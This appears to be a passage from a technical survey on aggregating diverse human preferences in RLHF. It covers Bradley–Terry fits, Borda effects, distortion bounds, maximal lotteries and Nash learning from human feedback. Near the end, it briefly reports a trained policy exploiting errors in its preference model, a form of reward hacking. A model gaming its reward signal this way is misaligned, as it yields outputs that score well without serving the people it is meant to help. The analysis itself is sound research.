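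Unanimity is also more common if the voters are principles. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind methods like Constitutional AI, where a judge might compare responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even if each of the three comparisons came out at random and independently, all three would favour the same response in a quarter of pairs. Violating unanimity would then mean giving the lower reward to a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

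A stronger objection is that these are worst cases. The proofs use responses positioned to cause the problem, so they don't show how often real data look like that. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from the Habermas Machine project, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. The researchers sampled 500 topics at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements by a 768-number embedding, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

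They compared it with a method that penalises reversals more directly. During fitting, this method may add a small correction to each response's linear reward. It keeps the corrections small while penalising each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. After fitting, it discards the corrections, and the remaining linear reward reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. Since both rewards used the same features, most of the Bradley–Terry reversals come from how the model was fitted rather than from the embedding.

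These figures come from the comparisons used to fit the reward, so the advantage may be smaller on new responses. The reward was also linear, on a frozen embedding. Researchers do not seem to have published the same count for a large reward model whose features also change during training. Most developers couldn't make that count from their existing data, because with one label per pair every preference looks unanimous.

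## Strength of preference and average welfare

Comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. In the lending example, the 60 who want a recommendation might be almost as happy with the overview, or they might find it useless. This difference affects how well a model serves people, but neither majority rule nor unanimity takes it into account.

To account for strength of preference, let rᵢ(y) be how much annotator i values response y. The average welfare of y, written W(y), is the mean of rᵢ(y) over the population. The average welfare of a policy is the mean of W(y) over the responses it produces.

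### Harsanyi's argument for averaging

The best-known argument for this standard is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Numbers represent how much the person values each outcome, and a lottery is worth the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.
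- The group's ranking of lotteries has the same form.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's value for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values. If everyone has the same positive weight, ranking outcomes by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by the average.

The second premise is the most disputed. Suppose two people want the only ticket, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under expected utility theory, the group must also be indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the ticket to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise for this reason in 1967.

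Equal weights also mean little unless everyone's values are in the same unit. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten changes the average but not that person's choices among lotteries. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to Arrow's theorem. It cites a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who traced Arrow's impossibility to his assumption that nobody can compare one person's values with another's. If we allow some comparison, averaging becomes a possible rule.

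Harsanyi's framework suits language models because a model is a lottery over responses. Annotators, however, compare specific responses rather than lotteries, so the data fit the framework less well. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which uses widely accepted axioms to defend average utility as a training goal, acknowledges this gap in a footnote.

### Two populations with the same votes

Here are two sets of values that the 100 annotators in the lending example could have, on a scale from 0 to 1 that we assume is the same for everyone:

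| | A (recommendation) | B (overview) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: the 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First population: the 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **First population: average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.24** |
| Second population: the 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second population: the 40 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Second population: average** | **0.92** | **0.46** | **0.36** |

Both populations rank the responses in the same way, so they give identical answers to every comparison. But average welfare is highest with B in the first population and with A in the second. The usual fit puts B first in both cases, so the second population gets half the average welfare that A would give it. Majority-vote labels put A first in both cases, so the first population gets an average welfare of 0.60 instead of the 0.94 that B would give it.

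The result also depends on the assumption of a common scale. If the 40 in the second population care ten times as much about everything as the table shows, the averages become 3.80 for A and 4.06 for B, and B becomes the better response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, which lowers each one's welfare by 0.05. For the other 20%, it raises welfare by 1, because it may determine whether they can afford college. Including the information would raise average welfare by 0.16, but users vote 80–20 against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

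### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other way of processing the comparisons would solve the problem in general. For any deterministic algorithm that turns comparisons into a reward, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, there is a population for which the reward ranks responses differently from average welfare. The two lending populations show why. They produce the same comparisons, so the algorithm must give both the same ranking, and no single ranking is right for both.

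They also prove that the usual fit can fail even when the majority prefers the response with higher average welfare in every pair. This happens in the second lending population, where average welfare and majority preference both rank A above B and B above C, but the fitted reward ranks B first.

The obstacle is the form of the question, not disagreement itself. If annotators gave each response a number, a least-squares fit would converge to the average of those numbers, however much people disagreed. But Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give such numbers consistently, and the numbers would still need a common unit.

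Borda scores depend on where a response falls in each annotator's ranking, so they tend to give very strong likes and dislikes less weight than an average would. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think it is always bad, because a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

The annotators in these examples always choose the response they value more. Real people choose less consistently when their preference is weaker, so their inconsistency might reveal how strongly they feel. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, even with this information, the ranking by average welfare can't be recovered from anonymous data when each type of person follows its own Bradley–Terry model.

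The reason is that the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who values one response above another by 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who values it more by 4 chooses it 98% of the time. The second person cares four times as much but moves the vote only about twice as far from 50%. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
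|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote, so it gets the highest reward.

They also looked for this effect in Pew Research Center surveys, estimating how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each possible answer. One question asked how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, but the answer one step milder had the highest Borda score. In 306 of 1,519 questions, they could change the Borda ranking just by changing how often they sampled each answer. People were describing themselves in these surveys, not judging a chatbot, so the figures don't show how often the problem affects training, but they do suggest that it doesn't require unusual opinions.

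### How much welfare training can lose

A method that can't always find the best response might still find a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short with a quantity called distortion. They divide the highest average welfare that any policy could achieve by the average welfare of the method's policy, and distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average welfare, and a distortion of 5 means that it might achieve only a fifth of it.

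They assume that all values lie between 0 and 1, and that annotator i prefers y to y' with probability

σ(η(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y')))

The choice sharpness η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Assuming that everyone has the same η supplies the common unit that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, because it treats a person who chooses more consistently as caring more.

Some inconsistency in annotators' choices is useful. If η is 5, the two lending populations no longer vote alike. In the first, the 60 barely distinguish A from B and often pick B, so A gets only 38% of the vote against B. In the second, A gets 70%. The usual fit then ranks the better response first in both populations. With perfectly consistent annotators, the loss has no upper limit. The 60 might value A at 1 and B at almost zero, while the 40 value all three responses at almost zero. The fit would still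 rank B first, even though its average welfare could be arbitrarily close to zero.

To limit the loss for a finite η, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it is L = 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, which is smaller. They show that for any two responses

η(ℓW(y) − LW(y')) ≤ P(y over y') − ½ ≤ η(LW(y) − ℓW(y'))

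The votes therefore say something about average welfare, though not precisely. If y beats the best response y* in a majority vote, the middle term is at least zero, so LW(y) is at least ℓW(y*). The welfare of y* is then at most L/ℓ times that of y, where

L/ℓ = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η this is close to η/2.

The Borda winner ŷ may lose to y* head to head, so the argument for Borda's rule takes two steps. Let W(D) be the average welfare of the responses the developer samples for comparison.

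1. The average Borda score is ½, so the winner's score is at least ½. By the upper bound, W(D) is at most L/ℓ times W(ŷ).
2. The winner's score is at least as high as that of y*. Applying the upper bound to ŷ and the lower bound to y* gives ℓW(y*) ≤ LW(ŷ) + (L − ℓ)W(D).

Substituting the first result into the second gives W(y*) ≤ (L/ℓ)²W(ŷ), so the distortion of Borda's rule is at most about η²/4 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion can be as high as about η, so the worst case lies between these two bounds.

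Part of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 10 and there are many possible responses. One of them is worth 1 to 4.8% of people and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other responses is worth 0.01 to the remaining 95.2% and nothing to the 4.8%. The special response has an average welfare of 0.048, five times that of any other. But every pair of responses splits the vote 50–50, because each person who values the special response has 100 times as much at stake as each of the others but only 20 times as much effect on the vote. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special response from the rest, so no method can do much better than guessing.

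Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below L/ℓ when there are many responses. With more comparisons per person, the limit still applies to Borda's rule and many others. One method, described in the next section, chooses a lottery over responses and achieves a distortion of exactly L/ℓ.

| Choice sharpness η | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for Borda's rule |
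|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

### Staying near the base policy

The bounds for Borda's rule assume that training can move the policy all the way to the response with the highest reward. In practice, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, so the order of lower-ranked responses matters too. Gölz and colleagues prove that, under this penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with η.

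The following case, with η at 10, is based on their proof. There are three responses:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 99.9% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the other 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Both y₁ and y₂ lose almost every comparison with y₃, but y₂ has a few devoted supporters and wins 0.10% of the time, while y₁ wins 0.06%. If y₃ appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as either of the others, the fitted reward is higher for y₂ than for y₁, because this small difference affects the fit more than the direct vote between them, which y₁ wins with 73%.

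This does no harm if the policy can move to y₃, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. But suppose the base policy produces y₁ and y₂ equally often and practically never produces y₃. A policy that has to stay close to the base policy can only shift probability between y₁ and y₂, and training shifts it towards y₂. People then get about a hundredth of the welfare they would have got from y₁.

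The loss can be even worse if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. For some ways of choosing pairs, Gölz and colleagues find no limit on the distortion at any given η.

Gölz and colleagues note that these results depend on a large difference between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the base policy produces. They leave open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) examines that question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

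Oko and colleagues clip the learned rewards to keep them within fixed limits. They also measure the mismatch between the two distributions with a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the distributions give to any response. In what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to ηB rather than exponentially. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best possible bound apart from the constant.

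The two papers are therefore compatible. In the example with y₃, annotators almost always see y₃ and the base policy almost never writes it, so B is very large. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

How reassuring this is depends on where a developer's comparisons come from. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators compare responses from its own models, which should keep the mismatch fairly small. Developers have less reason for confidence if they train on public comparisons of other companies' models, or if they deliberately widen the range of responses to bring out disagreement, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did in their five-country survey. Even a perfect match leaves the unavoidable loss, which at η = 10 is a factor of five in the worst case.

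### Asking richer questions

The most direct way to learn how strongly people feel is to ask them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a project called HelpSteer2-Preference, which recorded strength of preference and tried giving strong preferences more weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. The weighting helps if annotators use the rating scale in the same way, but one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

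If a vote splits 50–50, everyone might be indifferent, or two camps might hold strong and opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a basic ambiguity of forced choices, because an annotator with no preference still has to pick a side. A developer could separate the two cases by asking each person the same question more than once, since only indifferent people would often contradict themselves. Repeating the question also helps to tell error from disagreement.

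Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct direct preference optimisation. Let d be the gap between a person's values for two responses, and d̄ its average over people. The share who choose the first response is approximately

σ(d̄) + ½σ''(d̄) · Var(d)

where σ'' measures how the logistic curve bends. Ordinary training leaves out the second term and so mistakes the spread of opinion for a weaker or stronger average preference. Anonymous single labels can't reveal the variance, but pairs of labels from the same person can. The developer needs to know only that one person gave both labels, not who that person was.

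If every type of person labels every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly. For two types with gaps d₁ and d₂, the odds of choosing y over y' are e^(d₁) and e^(d₂). The chance that both choose y, divided by the chance that both choose y', is therefore e^(d₁ + d₂). Half the logarithm of this ratio is the average gap. Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking agreed with average welfare in 71.7% of test cases, against 67.4% for ordinary direct preference optimisation.

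However, the calculation uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the data but requires the developer to identify the types.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare, and that two are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. These findings are consistent with the impossibility results because the paper assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features and that everyone's vector of weights has the same length.

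Suppose people are asked about pairs that differ in every direction equally often. Each answer shows which side of a line the person's arrow falls on. Averaging the answers gives the arrows' average direction but no information about their lengths. The average direction is enough if all the lengths are equal, but assuming so rules out the case in the college-aid example, where some people have more at stake.

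Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the values people place on responses follow a joint normal distribution, so liking one response can be correlated with liking another. They prove that any set of pairwise vote shares is consistent with infinitely many such distributions, whereas best-of-three choices determine the distribution up to a choice of unit and zero point.

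Pairwise votes do not determine how many people like each response best. Suppose, for example, that people split 50–50 on every pair among three responses. If their views of the three are unrelated and equally variable, each response is the favourite of a third of them. If two of the responses are near-copies, the third is the favourite of about half, and each copy is the favourite of about a quarter.

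Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long annotators take to decide. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount b. The evidence drifts towards the better option at speed v, the difference in value between the two, so strong preferences produce quick decisions. Ignoring the times gives the Bradley–Terry model again, with probability σ(2bv) of choosing the better option.

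They count each choice as +1 or −1 and derive a weight for each response time so that the choice times its weight equals v on average. Averaging these products over many anonymous people then gives the average difference in value. They also show how to estimate b from the response times. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, even if each person makes only one choice.

The model requires everyone to have the same b. Otherwise a cautious person, who takes longer over every choice, seems to have weak preferences. Reading time is also a problem, because it could easily exceed deciding time when the responses are a page long. The researchers discuss adjustments for both.

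Their test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the preferences fitted separately to each person, on a scale where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Using response times raised the score from about 0.994 to 0.998. The gain is small, and the task is much simpler than judging text. Standard preference datasets also do not yet record response times.

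### Egalitarian goals

Average welfare can be high even when the result is bad for some people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, is higher for the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The maximin rule, which ranks responses only by their value to the worst-off person, also favours the first.

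One comparison per person doesn't give a developer enough information to apply either rule. The vote between these two responses is 50–50, as it would be if everyone valued them equally. To prefer the first response, the developer has to know that half the people are worse off with the second, and by how much.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that two comparisons per person are enough to pursue any welfare function, under mild conditions on the population. Shirali and colleagues seem to contradict this, concluding that preference data can support only an average, possibly a weighted one, which rules out Nash welfare and maximin. The two papers differ over whether the zero point of each person's scale is known.

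Another set of values for the lending example shows why the zero point matters. Suppose the 60 value A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0, and the 40 value them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A has a higher average than B, 0.68 compared with 0.44. But B is better under maximin, because the worst-off people get 0.4 from B and 0.2 from A.

If we add 0.3 to every value the 40 assign, the gaps between their values stay the same. They therefore give the same answers to pairwise and three-way questions, and in the drift-diffusion model they take just as long to decide. A still has the higher average, 0.80 compared with 0.56 for B. But the worst-off people now get 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so maximin now favours A.

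Ge and colleagues avoid this problem because a weighted sum of features has a built-in zero, so a constant can't be added to one person's values. Outside such a model, richer questions can be used to measure how much people gain or lose when one response replaces another, but not to identify who is worst off. A developer with an egalitarian goal has to decide that separately, for instance by treating a refusal as worth the same to everyone. Under that rule, the 40 in the last example gain 0.2 from the overview and lose 0.1 from the recommendation, compared with a refusal. The 60 gain from both, so maximin favours the overview.

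## Choosing a lottery instead of a score

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a developer can decide how often it should give each one. Votes between pairs of responses are enough to make that decision, without first scoring every response. One method is the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority comparison. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

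### The table of majority margins

The majority margin of y over y' is the share of annotators who prefer y minus the share who prefer y':

M(y, y') = P(y over y') − P(y' over y)

In the lending example, the margins are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommendation) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B (overview) | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| C (refusal) | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

In one game, two players each secretly pick a response, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the other's. Players may choose at random, with any probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities with which a player never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds one if the list of responses is short.

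In the lending example, the maximal lottery always picks A. Anyone who sometimes picks B or C loses 0.2 on those occasions to an opponent who always picks A. The same is true of any majority winner. Adding copies of the refusal doesn't change the result, whereas under Borda's rule it could change the winner.

With the three equal groups of 33 annotators, majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one third. A player who always picks A loses to one who always picks C, and a player who always picks B or C can be beaten in the same way. Picking each response a third of the time breaks even against every opponent, so it is the maximal lottery.

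If the groups are slightly unequal, the lottery changes only slightly. Suppose 35 annotators rank A over B over C, and the other two groups have 32 each. A now has the highest reward under the usual fit, so strong optimisation would make the model give A almost every time. The maximal lottery instead gives A and C 35% each and B 29%. C gains because B, the response that beats it, now loses to A by more. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to argue that a lottery reflects a divided population better than a single winner does.

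Liu and colleagues prove that, if no vote is tied, the lottery mixes responses only when there is no majority winner, and then it mixes at least three. It can't mix just two, because one would beat the other and an opponent could always pick the stronger one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries partly because a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt shows that no other rule for choosing lotteries satisfies a version of Arrow's main conditions. Arrow's impossibility doesn't apply because the rule produces a lottery, not a ranking. The independence condition is weaker than it sounds. It requires the comparison between any two lotteries over A and B to depend only on the votes between A and B, but adding C can still change how often A is chosen. The three equal groups would get A every time if only A and B were available, and a third of the time once C is added.

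### Nash learning from human feedback

No developer can fill in a table of margins for every possible response to every prompt, so Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, train a neural network to estimate the entries. This preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts P(y over y'). It can start as a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, which the developer then trains on human comparisons. Because it takes both responses together, it can represent a cycle.

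The players in the game are now policies. P(π over π') is the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π', averaged over prompts. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. This holds even when some annotators are indifferent, as long as they choose at random. Indifferent annotators may tend to pick the first response they see, so developers should vary the order.

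As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the base policy π₀. It applies to both players:

P(π over π') − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/β) KL(π' ‖ π₀)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For a single prompt it satisfies

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β P(y over π*)) / Z

This is the closed form for ordinary RLHF, except that the probability that y beats a response from the model itself replaces the fixed reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose better options more often but not always.

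A response's win rate against the model is a kind of Borda score in which the competitors are the model's own responses. In the lending example, B therefore scores higher than A whenever the model refuses more than 20% of the time. Suppose the base policy gives all three responses equally often. Under weak optimisation, refusals stay common and B is the most likely response. Stronger optimisation makes refusals rarer, and A overtakes B when β passes about 2.3. At β = 10, the model gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. At β = 50, it gives A 99% of the time. The policy approaches the maximal lottery only as the penalty becomes weak.

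### Training by self-play

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play. The model writes two responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winner more likely. But when preferences form a cycle, training can keep shifting from one response to another without settling. When the model gives A too often, C starts to win, then B beats C, and then A beats B again.

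Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the base policy. They prove that the current policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, is at most a constant divided by the number of steps. In many older methods, only the average of all policies from training is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium, so a developer would have to store many copies of a large model. The proof assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, and the version for language models is an approximation.

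They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A preference model with 3 billion parameters learned from 92,820 human comparisons, and smaller language models then trained against it for 10,000 steps. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results in place of people. The opponent's blend made a large difference:

| Weight of the base policy in the opponent | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|
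| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (always the base policy) | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is the best result from many settings, and the uneven results around it suggest that luck in training played a part. The preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model used for RLHF (78% against 76% at their peaks), which could account for some of the gain. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either method is better. The experiment used one AI judge and had no record of who disagreed with whom, so it can't show whether Nash learning handles conflicting preferences better.

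Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested that in a much simpler setting. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. One test used the rankings from their five-person example, where blue is the majority winner but red wins under Borda's rule. RLHF produced red almost every time, and a self-play method produced blue. When green was removed from the options, both methods produced blue. When preferences formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, although nothing in the data favoured it.

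Later methods are meant to produce stronger chatbots. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, report runs of Direct Nash Optimization from 2024. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o added one of its own and rated them all. The researchers kept pairs with clearly different ratings and trained the model on them with the direct preference optimisation loss. GPT-4o then judged the model's answers against its own. After a correction for length, the rate at which it preferred the model's answers rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

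GPT-4o therefore supplied the training ratings, wrote the responses that the trained models were compared against, and judged the comparisons. Language models used as judges tend to favour models trained on the judge's own output. When open-weight models supplied the ratings instead, the Llama run kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral run 82%, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's ratings. Each result comes from a single run.

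These gains provide little evidence about lotteries, because the method rates each response on a common scale. Such ratings can't form a cycle, so the practical version brings back the single number that the theory was meant to avoid. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. They also cite results for two other methods on the same benchmark. INPO, which does use a pairwise preference model, reached 42.6%, and SimPO, which scores responses separately, reached 44.7%. The two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so the comparison isn't fair, but it provides no evidence that dropping the score is enough to improve a chatbot.

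### Why the lottery has the lowest distortion

The theoretical case is stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The proof takes one step from their straight-line bounds on the logistic curve. Let π be the lottery and y* the response with the highest average welfare. Averaging the upper bound over the lottery's responses gives

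P(π over y*) − ½ ≤ η(L W(π) − ℓ W(y*))

The left side can't be negative, because nothing beats the lottery. So W(y*) is at most L/ℓ times W(π), and L/ℓ is exactly the unavoidable distortion. The upper bound for Borda's rule is (L/ℓ)².

The guarantee also holds with the penalty. The trained policy beats or ties with every policy at least as close to the base policy, so the same argument applies to the best of those. How the developer samples responses for comparison doesn't matter, as long as the vote shares are accurate. Nash learning avoids the exponential losses possible under ordinary RLHF because it compares responses that the policy itself might give.

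This guarantee covers the worst case, and Borda's rule can do better for a particular population. In the first of the two lending populations with perfectly consistent annotators, average welfare is higher under B, the Borda winner, than under A.

### Forty people get their last choice

In the lending example, 40 annotators rank A last, but the maximal lottery always picks A. It would do the same with a majority of 51 to 49. Liu and colleagues describe Nash learning as a way of preserving minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no majority winner. Their proof that majority winners become rare assumes that people rank responses largely at random, which doesn't fit two groups with settled preferences.

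This result can be defended as majority rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method follows the majority where RLHF does not. The penalty also makes the result less extreme, since at β = 10 the model still gives the overview 31% of the time. But that share depends on how often the base policy gave overviews as well as on what the 40 annotators want.

A developer might prefer to give each response in proportion to its support. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the vote share in the game's payoff with other functions of it, and prove that no smooth function can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches these proportions. Many functions do preserve the majority winner, so the game is much better suited to finding winners than to representing proportions.

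### Near-duplicates and narrow majorities

Exact copies of a response share its probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. In the three-way cycle, if the developer adds a rewording of A that does as well as A against B and C, and 51% of annotators prefer the rewording to the original, the lottery gives the rewording all of A's one-third probability and the original none.

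That may not matter, since users still get the same advice a third of the time. But near-copies can help a different answer. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, so the lottery always picks A. If we add a rewording of A that beats the original by 51 to 49 but loses to B by the same margin, the three answers form a cycle, and the lottery picks B a third of the time.

Narrow majorities are a problem even without near-copies. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that Nash learning treats estimated vote shares as the truth. If the population prefers A to B by 51 to 49, a random sample of 100 annotators will favour B about 38% of the time, and the maximal lottery will then switch entirely from A to B. The penalty reduces this swing. Munos and colleagues used a penalty equivalent to β = 125, which would make the model give A 78% of the time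 after a 51–49 vote and 22% after a 49–51 vote if the base policy gave A and B equally often.

Ahmed and colleagues propose training the policy for the worst case among all vote shares close to the estimates. In five of the six set-ups they tested on summaries, AI judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with Nash-MD. The developer still has to decide how far the true shares might be from the estimates.

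### When a random answer is acceptable

Chance seems a reasonable way to choose among colours or styles of poem. It is harder to defend when two people in the same position ask about lending money and one gets a recommendation while the other gets a refusal. Some people would consider this fair, for the same reason they would toss a coin to decide who gets the only ticket, but neither user knows there was a lottery.

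The objection is more serious for safety. If a model complies with a dangerous request a third of the time, someone who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting an answer. Random answers are also a problem for factual questions, since at most one of several conflicting answers is right. Liu and colleagues themselves say that diversity matters most when a prompt asks for opinions rather than facts.

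One reply is that the lottery is random only when no response wins a majority against all the others. If most annotators know the right answer, or agree that the model should refuse, the lottery picks that response every time. A developer could also rule out unsafe responses first, so that the lottery chooses only among the rest, but would then need another way to resolve disagreements about what is unsafe.

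### Cost and the preference model's mistakes

A reward model can rank eight responses with eight scores, while a preference model needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair. Training also requires the opponent to generate a second response at each step.

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model has an advantage over a reward model because the true share of people who prefer y to y' does not depend on which responses the developer sampled, while the reward that best fits the data does. This independence holds exactly only with unlimited data and a perfect model. A real preference model has to generalise to responses nobody has compared, and its errors can produce a cycle that is absent from people's preferences, which makes the language model randomise its answers needlessly.

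Policies can also exploit errors in the preference model. The model that Munos and colleagues trained only against the base policy beat that policy 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF model 85% of the time. They suspect it had learned to exploit the preference model in ways specific to that opponent.

Shi and colleagues prove that the lottery still picks the majority winner when the predicted shares are wrong, provided that the preference model predicts the right winner for every pair. If there is no majority winner, the lottery should use only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. This also requires the predictions for y over y' and for y' over y to add up to one. Several preference models in use don't ensure this, but a developer can fix it by querying the model in both orders and averaging the results. Predicting every majority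 correctly is much harder. The preference model in the summarisation experiment agreed with human choices on at most 78% of its test pairs, which the researchers had limited to cases where annotators were confident.

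## How optimisation magnifies a small lead in reward

Most developers still train a language model against a single reward. In the lending example, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for the recommendation (A), 1.55 for the overview (B) and 0 for the refusal (C). These rewards are a compromise, and B leads A by only 0.31. How often the policy gives each response depends on these rewards and on the optimisation strength β.

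Suppose the base policy gives the three responses equally often. The closed-form optimum then gives these shares:

| β | A (recommendation) | B (overview) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 95.5% | about 0% |

At β = 10 the model almost always gives the overview, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the recommendation. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in a reward model can become serious in this way. They add that even if a reward model has good properties, the policy trained with it may not.

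Borda's rule determines which response benefits, but optimisation causes the concentration. With only two responses, the reward model reproduces a 60–40 vote exactly, and the policy's odds are the vote's odds raised to the power β. The split stays at 60–40 when β is 1, but becomes 88–12 when β is 5 and 98–2 when β is 10. Majority-vote labels would also concentrate the policy, but on A. With that method's rewards of 1.76, 0 and −1.76, the policy gives A 83% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 5.

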